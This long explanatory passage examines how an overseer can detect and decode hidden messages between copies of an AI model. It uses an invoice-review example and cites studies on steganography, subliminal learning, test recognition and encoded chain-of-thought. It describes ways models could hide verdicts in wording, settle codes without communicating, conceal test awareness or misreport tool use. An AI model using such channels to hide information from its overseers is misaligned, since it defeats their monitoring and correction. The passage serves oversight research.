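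The overseer must also suspect that a text contains a hidden message. Motwani and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which the overseer and the receiver were the same model with the same information, but the overseer first had to decide whether there was a message to decode. They point out that a real overseer could assume there was, which would put it in the receiver's position. But it would then also extract "messages" from innocent text.

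The most important assumption is that the overseer can recognise a correct decoding. In the example, an overseer with one guess is right 40 percent of the time but doesn't know when it is right. With two guesses, one of them is correct 70 percent of the time, but the overseer has read the message only if it can tell which one.

In the accounts department, the overseer often could not tell which code was right, because all 24 pairings give a sensible verdict. The overseer could check the invoice, and the payer would need a similar check to work through the list of codes as described above. With a longer message, most wrong codes would produce nonsense, so the overseer could try codes until one produced readable text.

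## Running the model to recover a message

Replaying the payer may not reveal what the reviewer's message meant, because the payer can hold a payment without mentioning a hidden verdict. The overseer can try to infer the verdict from the payer's behaviour or the reviewer's choice of words, or ask a fresh copy of the model what the message meant.

| Method | Input | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
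| Replay the receiver | The receiver's context, with the real message and with substitutes | How often the receiver takes each action | Two verdicts lead to the same action, or the effect is rare or delayed |
| Run the sender | The sender's context, edited to fit each possible verdict | The probability of the real message under each verdict | The true verdict is not on the list, or the edited contexts are unrealistic |
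| Ask a copy | The message and a question about it | A statement in words | The copy refuses, misleads or lacks the relevant context |

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

The overseer restores the payer's context to the moment before the message arrived and adds "My check of invoice 1182 is complete". It runs the payer many times from that point and counts how often the payer holds the payment. The overseer then repeats the runs with "I have checked invoice 1182" in the same place. If the payer holds the payment in 70 percent of runs with the first message and 10 percent with the second, the wording is affecting the payment.

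This shows the overseer a difference in behaviour but doesn't translate the message. To tell "wrong amount" from "suspected fraud", the overseer might have to continue the replays until the payer either asks the supplier for a corrected invoice or alerts the fraud team. If the payer treats two verdicts identically to the end, replays can't distinguish them.

Deleting the message is a poor test, because the payer may be waiting for a confirmation, whatever it says, before it pays. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which studies agents that exchange single symbols, compares three versions of the same moment. The receiver gets the sender's actual message, silence, or the symbol that the same sender produced at the same step of the next episode. The swapped symbol is as typical of the sender as the real one but is about something else. In the accounts department, the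 overseer could give the payer the reviewer's message about another invoice, with the invoice number changed.

The overseer could also reword the message and check whether the payer's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the message may still contain a code that survived the rewording. Anwar and colleagues note that an earlier test based on paraphrases misses such codes.

Copies of one model often respond differently to the same message, so the overseer also needs control runs in which nothing changes. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven copies of a DeepSeek model play Werewolf, a game in which players try to vote out two hidden werewolves. They saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one player's remarks reworded. A program and a second model checked that each rewording kept the original content.

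When Li and colleagues replayed a day without rewording anything, as a control, 14.2 percent of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. A neutral paraphrase changed no more votes than that. Simpler or more elaborate language changed about 2 percentage points more than the control runs and about 4 points more than the neutral paraphrase, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without control runs, an overseer might have attributed the whole 14 percent to the rewording. The experiment covers one model and one game, but it suggests that the wording of ordinary messages has a small effect, so a gap between 70 and 10 percent would need another explanation.

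The control runs should go through the same software as the altered ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, first re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then compares a changed action with a placebo, which is the agent's original action put through the same process of restoring and continuing the run. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which tests how the presentation of search results affects which sources a model cites, compares each altered transcript with the original and stops if anything besides the intended field has changed.

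### How many replays are enough

Suppose the payer holds the payment with probability p₁ after one wording and p₂ after another, and let p̄ be the average of the two. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed with each wording is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of the cases where the wording makes no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a hold rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, the overseer needs about 199 runs with each wording. To tell 10 percent from 12 percent, the overseer needs about 3,800 with each. Ten with each are enough to tell 10 percent from 70 percent, although the approximation is rough for so few runs.

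More comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. Four wordings make six pairs. If the overseer divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate among those pairs, it needs about 310 runs per wording to detect the difference between 10 and 20 percent.

The overseer can reduce the noise by keeping everything before the change identical across replays. In the Werewolf experiment, the control and reworded replays used the same stored responses up to the first reworded remark, so they could differ only from that point on.

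### Choosing a substitute

A substitute message can change the payer's behaviour for reasons unrelated to a hidden verdict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they processed various texts. Models that had been through the later stages of training were three to four times less uncertain on their own text than on text from elsewhere. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. If the overseer has a different model reword the reviewer's message, the payer may therefore become less predictable just because the text is unfamiliar.

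Substitutes written by hand have a similar problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. They recommend letting the model generate many continuations and choosing one with the desired property. The overseer can likewise run the reviewer several times on its own context and use the different messages it writes as substitutes.

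### Why identical runs differ

Even at temperature 0, with no random sampling, two runs on the same context can produce different texts. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

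The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230, and if it adds another 4, it stores 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and stores 1,240. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

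Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to batching, though many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The payer's scores can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can when two candidates are almost tied.

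The laboratory rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach. The fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's output, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Many models also send each token through only some of their parts, and *DiFR* notes that the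 selection can depend on other users' text in the same batch.

The overseer can still estimate how often the payer holds a payment. Server load doesn't depend on the reviewer's verdict, so, like fresh sampling noise, it can't protect the message. But server load does affect attempts to reproduce a particular response. In the refund example, a recorded draw of 0.70 falls well inside the stretch for escalation, but a draw almost exactly on the boundary at 0.637 might select either of two tokens. An overseer who has the payer's original response can avoid this problem by feeding its tokens to the model and computing their probabilities instead of regenerating the text.

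The surrounding software can cause much larger errors. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with new models to predict how often they will misbehave. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also replays GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which resembles an overseer's replay of the payer. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at different rates in the replay than in real use, and for the worst predictions this mismatch mattered more than using conversations from an older model. One kind of misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while claiming to search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

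Tools are harder to reproduce than text. A payer that checks the ledger during a replay should see it as it stood that morning, and the overseer must not let the payer send real payments. OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools for its coding agents, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. This additional material raised the share of simulated runs that a judge model mistook for real ones from 11.6 percent to 49.5 percent, where 50 percent would mean that the judge was guessing.

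### Running the sender under each possible verdict

The overseer can also try to work out which verdict would have made the reviewer write this particular sentence. If its records of the reviewer are complete, it may be able to read the verdict there instead. The method is useful when the records are incomplete but the possible verdicts are few enough to list, for example when the company did not store the reviewer's reasoning but knows that there are only four.

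The overseer prepares four versions of the reviewer's context, one for each verdict, and finds the probability of "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" in each. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities, called likelihoods, with the prior, which is how probable each verdict was before the message:

P(verdict | message) = P(message | verdict) × P(verdict) / P(message).

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all four verdicts. The likelihoods in the table are invented, and the last two columns apply the rule to a different prior.

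| Verdict | Likelihood | Result with equal priors | Realistic prior | Result with realistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 0.40 | 77% | 5% | 30% |
| In order | 0.05 | 10% | 90% | 67% |
| Duplicate | 0.05 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Suspected fraud | 0.02 | 4% | 2% | 1% |

With equal priors, the overseer divides 0.40 by the total of 0.52 and gets a 77 percent probability that the amount is wrong. But if nine invoices in ten are in order, "in order" is still the most probable verdict after the same sentence. The sentence still raises the probability of a wrong amount from 5 to 30 percent, which might justify a second look at the invoice.

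The overseer can calculate a likelihood without hundreds of runs by feeding the sentence into the model, reading off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplying these probabilities together. Small numerical differences between runs also affect the token probabilities, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies this effect. The differences matter little when the likelihoods are far apart. If the sentence has ten tokens and each probability might be off by 1 percent, the 77 percent in the table could become anything from 73 to 80 percent.

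The calculation takes longer if the reviewer reasons before it writes. Many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same verdict, and the probability of the sentence depends on which chain came before it. For each verdict, the overseer has to generate a sample of chains, compute the probability of the sentence after each one, and take the average.

The four contexts also have to be believable. The simplest way to make the reviewer think the amount is wrong is to insert that conclusion into its notes, but models sometimes notice such edits or ignore them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and big-budget video games, and then inserted text arguing for the option they normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 percent of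 these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it also returned to its usual preference 49 percent of the time, often without mentioning anything odd. A reviewer with a false verdict in its notes might likewise return to the verdict that the invoice supports. The overseer could avoid this contradiction between notes and invoice by changing the invoice instead, but would have to make the same change in every document that mentions the amount.

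The overseer's list must also include the true verdict. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed verdicts add up to 100 percent even if the reviewer was reporting something else, such as a missing signature. If the text is very unlikely under every verdict, the list may be missing the true one. A high probability for one verdict also doesn't prove that the reviewer meant to send it. A reviewer that suspects fraud might write more stiffly without using any code, and the calculation would still pick up the difference.

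### Asking a fresh copy

The quickest method is to show a new copy the message and ask what it means, or ask which code it would use to hide one of four verdicts in such a sentence. Either question takes a single run, and the copy answers in plain words.

The copy may answer the second question wrongly just because its situation differs from the reviewer's, as the number-naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues showed. A fresh copy also lacks the documents the reviewer read. The overseer can reduce both problems by asking its question at the end of the reviewer's or the payer's full context.

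A model may also refuse to answer, because a request to design a hidden code looks like a request for help with deception, or it may answer falsely. The fresh copy has the same weights as the two suspected copies. If those weights lead the two copies to hide a message from the overseer, they may also lead the fresh copy to hide what the message means. The question makes this easier by revealing who is asking and why.

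Even an honest copy may fail to decode a message that is there. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) therefore tests encoding and decoding separately. A fixed program checks whether the sender's text contains the message, and a model tries to read it. Some messages were in forms the researchers had not expected, and counting them changed which model appeared best at encoding.

If the overseer reproduces all the text exactly, the payer cannot tell from it that this is a replay. The payer may suspect a test, but the real payer had the same reasons for suspicion and acted on them in the same way.

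That protection lasts only while the replay matches the original. A substituted message, an implausible ledger entry or a stray formatting mark can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software added tags to some messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags did not appear in the normal view of the transcript, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed its answers considerably.

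### How well models recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

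In OpenAI's replay experiments, whether GPT-5.2 recognized a test depended heavily on the material it was shown. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the model classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.12 percent of replayed conversations and 5.38 percent of real ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. A direct question about hidden codes is at least as conspicuous as an exam question, while a replay of an ordinary morning in the accounts department is less so.

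Both experiments depend on the model classifying transcripts honestly, which *EvalDetectBench* describes as an untested assumption. A model that concealed its ability to recognise tests would score too low. However, the case for exact replay does not depend on these scores.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. OpenAI, however, states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. What a model says also doesn't fully show what it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier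 could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal numbers of all six models studied.

An overseer should therefore give little weight to a copy's statement that a message contains nothing hidden. A positive answer is more useful because the overseer can check it. If the copy says that "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" signals a wrong amount, the overseer can substitute that sentence into other replays and see whether the payer starts holding payments.

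### Recognising a correct decoding

Trying codes until one produces readable text works only if the hidden message is long enough. Shannon's 1949 paper provides a way to estimate how much text is needed before only one code remains. He called this length the unicity distance:

unicity distance = uncertainty about the key / redundancy per letter.

Suppose there are about a million (2²⁰) equally likely codes, which is 20 bits of uncertainty. The redundancy comes from how predictable the hidden text is. If all 26 letters were equally likely in every position, each letter would carry 4.7 bits. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits, because the surrounding text makes many of them easy to guess, and the remaining 3.2 bits are redundant.

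A wrong code turns the message into more or less random letters. The fraction of n-letter strings that read as English is about 2^(−3.2n), so the expected number of wrong codes that produce readable text is 2^(20 − 3.2n).

| Length of hidden text | Wrong codes that still give readable text |
|---|---|
| 4 letters | about 150 |
| 6 letters | 1.7 |
| 7 letters | 0.2 |
| 10 letters | 0.0002 |

The unicity distance is 20/3.2 = 6.25 letters, so the overseer needs about seven letters of the hidden text. The cover text may be far longer. At two bits per message, the reviewer would need about 17 messages to send seven letters at 4.7 bits each.

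The calculation does not work for a single-bit message. If the reviewer uses one wording for "pay" and another for "hold", there are two possible codes, and both produce a sensible answer. The redundancy is therefore zero, and the formula has no finite result. The four invoice verdicts have the same problem when they are equally likely.

Unequal frequencies help the overseer if the copies keep using the same code. Suppose that the verdicts have the realistic prior from the earlier table and that the overseer considers all 24 codes equally likely. The overseer learns nothing new from one message. But if the same wording appears for four unrelated invoices in a row, the odds are about 90,000 to 1 that it means "in order", because four such invoices are very unlikely to all have the same kind of problem. Working out which wordings stand for the rarer verdicts takes much longer.

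The overseer can also confirm a one-bit code by experiment. It takes 20 recorded invoices, picks one of the two wordings at random for each and replays the payer. If the wording has no effect, a proposed code will correctly predict each hold or payment half the time, and the probability of 20 correct predictions is about one in a million. That figure applies only if the overseer chose the code before the replays. If it searched through a million codes for one that fitted the results, it should expect to find one by chance, and would have to test that code on new replays.

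## Whether copies read each other better than other models do

An overseer who asks a copy of the payer about a suspicious message relies on the same weights that may have led the payer to hide it. The overseer could avoid this problem by asking a different model that the company trusts more, but only if that model can read the message as well as a copy can. Several research groups have compared how well models decode messages from their own copies and from other models.

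### Separating skill from affinity

A copy of the sender may decode more of its messages than another model simply because it is better at decoding. Affinity is the advantage that a model has only with messages from its own copies. To measure it, researchers need both models to read both sets of messages. Let s(A, B) be the share of model A's messages that model B decodes. Then

affinity = ½ × [s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, B) − s(B, A)].

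If A is the better decoder by the same margin on both sets, the margin raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it cancels out. If A's messages are easier for everyone, s(A, A) and s(A, B) rise together, which also leaves the result unchanged. Suppose A decodes 90 percent of its own messages and 80 percent of B's, while B decodes 50 percent of A's messages and 40 percent of its own. A's 40-point lead on its own messages then reflects better decoding in general rather than affinity, and the result is ½ × (40 − 40) = 0.

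### When every reader has the key or the rule

In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave several models a list of numbers to use as a key and asked each to encode a short message by any method. The models decoding the messages had the same list but no description of the method, and no model could run code. OpenAI's o3-mini was especially good at encoding, and DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as often as o3-mini itself did.

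A related test suggests why. The researchers asked o3-mini to hide messages in ordinary text and examined each step. It mostly chose simple, well-known ciphers and often ignored the key, so a reader without the key was at no disadvantage. The receiver often tried one method after another until readable text appeared, which any capable model can do.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues compared newer models and also found no affinity for simple encodings. They told both the sender and the receiver which encoding rule to use, and the table covers texts that followed the rule as written.

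| Messages written by | Decoded by Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Decoded by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 41 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The formula gives an affinity of −0.4 percentage points, which is effectively zero. An overseer who knows the rule could use either model.

### When the rule leaves something open

The full experiment covered 7,200 texts, 400 for each combination of three models and six rules. Each sender answered an everyday request and hid a phrase of up to 20 characters in its answer. A copy of the sender then tried to recover the phrase, knowing the rule and roughly what kind of phrase to expect. A program that knew the phrase also checked whether the text contained it.

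One rule required the sender to use binary code but did not specify what should represent the digits. The program's original checks looked for written zeros and ones and found no messages in the 400 texts by Gemini-3.5-Flash, but copies of Gemini recovered 331 of the phrases. The researchers found that Gemini had often represented the digits by the lengths of its words or by their first letters. After they added checks for such patterns, the program found another 706 messages across all six rules, 675 of them written by Gemini. These matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the new checks found none when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated phrases.

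All three models then read the same 158 texts, which had messages encoded in their word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. But Gemini had written 153 of the texts and GPT the other five, so most of the gap could come either from Gemini being better at decoding in general or from it being better at reading text written by its own copies.

The published counts imply that Gemini decoded at least four of GPT's five messages, while GPT decoded three, so a different model did better on these few messages than a copy of the sender. GPT decoded only 16 of Gemini's 153 messages, or 10 percent, compared with 60 percent of its own. The formula gives an affinity of 24 to 35 points, depending on which message Gemini missed, but this figure is unreliable because half of the calculation depends on five messages. Gemini also scored so close to 100 percent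 that its results cannot show whether GPT's messages were easier than its own.

Guidance removed much of the gap. Tailor and colleagues took 72 of Gemini's texts, 12 for each of the six added patterns, and told the other two models where the message was and how to extract it. Claude's recoveries rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Claude had mainly lacked knowledge of the pattern, which an overseer can supply in an instruction after finding it. GPT had more trouble with the extraction. It reconstructed 29 messages from the symbols it had extracted and all 72 when the researchers supplied the correct symbols. An ordinary program can do this kind of extraction without error. An overseer should still expect lower success rates, because the researchers used the known phrases to mark where each message began and ended.

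Gemini's use of word lengths resembles a partial Schelling encoding, since the rule fixed most of the code and the copies settled the rest without communicating. The o3-mini experiment also left the method open, but the sender chose familiar ciphers that other models also tried. Copies therefore seem to have an advantage when the sender chooses an unusual way to fill in what the instructions leave open, and the advantage shrinks once somebody identifies the pattern. A copy may be most useful to an overseer for detecting that a pattern exists.

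A copy's reading can also differ from what the text encodes. The researchers edited 58 texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one character, and Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases, the edited phrase in four and something else in ten. It still answered "media molds us" after an edit changed the phrase to "meeia molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was evidently reading the texts but may have corrected unlikely spellings. An overseer should therefore use a program, where possible, to find out what the sender encoded, and a replay to find out what the receiver understood.

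In 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, the phrase did not appear openly in the text and none of the program's checks could reconstruct it. Gemini accounted for 498 of these, Claude for 347 and GPT for 101. Some of the texts may contain patterns that the program doesn't cover. In others, the receiver may have filled in an incomplete message. Under two rules based on the first letters of sentences, copies recovered 294 phrases even though the sender had not put every letter in its required place. The 946 cases could still include codes that only copies can read, as well as codes that other models would read easily.

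### Keys stored in the weights

In the study that tested o3-mini, models also had to produce their own key, the Latin name of a bird species. The receiver then had to guess which bird the sender had chosen, and a copy guesses from the same probability distribution as the sender. GPT-4.1 decoded about half of the messages that it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse. If wrong guesses caused all the failures, the earlier agreement formula implies that an overseer who always tried GPT-4.1's most common bird would succeed between 50 and 71 percent of the time.

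Next, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on phrases that mentioned one particular bird, which in effect stored a key in its weights. The model then used that bird as its key more often, and no other model could decode its messages.

Such a key blocks other models because nothing in their weights or contexts makes the right bird more likely. It doesn't block an overseer who has the fine-tuned weights, however long the key is, because, by the replay argument, a duplicate will produce the key the same way the receiver does.

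A bird's name is a weak key because there are only roughly 11,000 species, which gives about 13.4 bits. By Shannon's formula, five letters of hidden English would usually be enough to identify the right bird. An overseer who knew the method could try every species without using a language model. The other models failed in the experiment because each had to come up with the bird on its own.

### When copies stop being identical

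Fine-tuning can also leave the overseer with the wrong weights. Suppose a model originally chooses among four codes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97. The overseer has the sender's whole context and tries the code that its own version of the model chooses most often.

| Reviewer | Payer | Overseer's version | Copies agree | Overseer's first guess is right |
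|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 30% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 94% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Original | 94% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | Original | Fine-tuned | 11% | 97% |

In the third row, the change in the weights works like a key that the overseer lacks. Decoding with the old weights is less accurate than guessing at random, which would be right 25 percent of the time. In the last row, only the reviewer has changed, so the payer usually fails to decode the message.

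A company can fine-tune a model without altering the original file by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with the original weights. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, one common kind of adapter has 65,536 numbers. Two copies with the same adapter have the same effective weights, but an overseer who loads only the original file has a different model.

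The overseer should also run the model at the numerical precision that the payer uses. Companies often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. According to *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), quantization can change a preference that a model picked up in training.

Continual learning, in which a copy's weights keep changing as it works, makes it harder to separate how an agent decides from what it has seen. If the payer's software adjusts its weights after every delivery note, the weights come to depend on the notes, and an overseer with this morning's weights may be unable to reproduce this afternoon's payer. The overseer would need either the weights from when the message arrived or everything required to repeat the updates, including the notes, their order and any random numbers the training used. If only the payer learns from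 a note, its weights also diverge from the other copy's, and the two may lose a code they once shared.

### Signals absorbed through training

A copy can also acquire information by training on another copy's text, even if it can't read that information in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes text with no apparent connection to the trait, often sequences of numbers. Researchers then train a "student" model to predict that text, and the student starts to name owls as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes prompts that give the teacher a few starting numbers, such as 998, 799 and 388, and ask for 30 more.

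Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise an argument by Cloud and colleagues for why a shared starting point helps. It applies most directly to a teacher that acquired its trait through a small amount of extra training. Call the shared starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's output on any text differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

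δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this change points in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

δ · Δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The sum can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights responds differently to the same training, so the argument no longer rules out a step against the teacher's change.

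Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the effect ever reaches a different model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats in 1.2 percent of answers, down from 2.0 percent before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that was good at counting letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. A student built on the same model improved at counting letters, while one built on Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, almost the same as its control's 9.3 percent. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student that had not named cats once in 1,000 answers did so in a few percent of answers after training on a Qwen model's numbers. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57 to 80 percent.

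Work by Tang and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They trained thousands of students and counted how many ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small research models, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo.

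| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore cross between models, but it is usually so much weaker that a smaller experiment could miss it. But when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on its text, a teacher from a different model had a larger effect than one from the student's own model in 13 of 30 pairs.

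Subliminal learning doesn't help the payer decode this morning's message. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which models could not identify the transmitted trait even with hundreds or thousands of examples in their context. Subliminal learning matters if the company later trains the payer on a year of the reviewer's messages. An overseer with the payer's weights can test for the effect first by training one copy on those messages and another on similar messages from a trusted source, then comparing how the two handle invoices.

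A difference between the trained copies would be good evidence of a hidden signal, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence against one. The animal experiments in *Subliminal Steering* produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's trait came from an instruction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait can disappear if the student's instructions change between training and testing. The overseer could also miss a signal by asking about the wrong subject. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents audited fine-tuned models and found subliminal training the hardest kind of tampering to detect.

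The overseer can also look for the instruction that would have made the teacher write the text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the teacher's own instruction s* should predict its text best. With y for the text and x for the request that produced it, the average prediction error under another instruction s is

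average of −log P(y | x, s) = H + D(s),

where H is the unavoidable error due to the teacher's random sampling. D(s) measures how far the model's distribution under s differs from its distribution under s*, and it is zero when the two match.

The method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that predicts the text well when used in place of the written instruction. It then prompts the model to put these numbers into words and builds an instruction one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the text. On numbers from a Qwen teacher, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed instructions after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, never named it. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had barely changed the behaviour of Llama students in ordinary training.

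### A different model as the reader

An overseer with the sender's weights can compare a message's probability under each possible verdict. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether this comparison also works with other models. Amram told Olmo, a small open model, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpfully. He removed answers with visible signs of the instruction and tried to distinguish the rest from answers that Olmo wrote without it.

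Some of the readers were base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. They compared each answer's probability after a description of a secretly harmful assistant with its probability after a neutral description. The Qwen chat model made the same comparison using the actual instructions. Two other readers were asked which instructions had produced each answer. The scores are AUROCs for sets of 30 answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

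| Reader | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo base model | Compare probabilities | 0.94 |
| Qwen base model | Compare probabilities | 0.82 |
| Qwen chat model | Compare probabilities | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | Answer a question | 0.48 |
| Olmo chat model, which wrote the answers | Answer a question | 0.36 |

The Olmo chat model did best when it compared probabilities under the actual instructions, though it could not answer the question correctly. An overseer who only questions a copy may therefore miss information that the same weights can provide. Qwen's base model did much better than either model that had to answer a question, so an overseer can read part of the signal without the sender's weights. Amram suggests that base models from different developers resemble each other because they learn from similar text, while later training makes chat models diverge.

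A base model may also be harder for a deceptive sender to influence, since it only supplies probabilities and has no training as an assistant. Amram considers this a possible advantage but calls it speculative. (Examining a model's internal activations is a different method, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found no trace of the hidden animal there.)

These results do not show that a base model could decode the reviewer's message. Olmo's answers carried only faint, unintended traces of its instructions. In a similar test with number sequences, the Olmo base model scored 0.62 from one sequence and 0.96 from 30, so an overseer might need many messages that share the same hidden cause. The verdicts in the accounts department change from one invoice to the next, so the overseer could not simply add up the evidence across them.

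The base models also overstated the strength of their evidence. Amram could correct for this by sampling answers from the suspected model under each possible instruction, but samples from a different model did not work. A trusted outside model can therefore help an overseer decide which explanation fits best, but the overseer still needs the sender's weights to judge how confident to be.

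## Encoded reasoning within a single chain of thought

A copy can also leave hidden messages for itself. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, stays in the context while the model writes the rest. The copy can therefore put information in an early line, in a form that the overseer misreads, and use it when writing later lines.

Suppose the payer has to schedule nine payments without overdrawing the account. Normally it would write down the balance after each payment. Instead, it writes comments about the suppliers, using "reliable" when the account can cover the next payment and "prompt" when it can't. An overseer who reads these only as comments about suppliers learns nothing about the account.

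An overseer who has kept every token can rerun the model from any line of its chain of thought, but still has to translate whatever encoding the model is using into something a person can read.

### What one step can pass to the next

A chain of thought can also be uninformative without containing a code. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning load-bearing if the model uses its specific tokens to solve the task, as the payer uses "reliable" and "prompt". In internalised reasoning, the model solves the task in its intermediate numbers while it writes, and the choice of tokens hardly matters. In vacuous reasoning, the text doesn't help the model at all.

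Text can also be merely hard to read. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) mentions a report that GPT-5 used words like "marinade" in its chain of thought for no clear reason. Such a word might be a private abbreviation, a meaningless habit or part of a code, and the overseer can't tell which just from its being odd.

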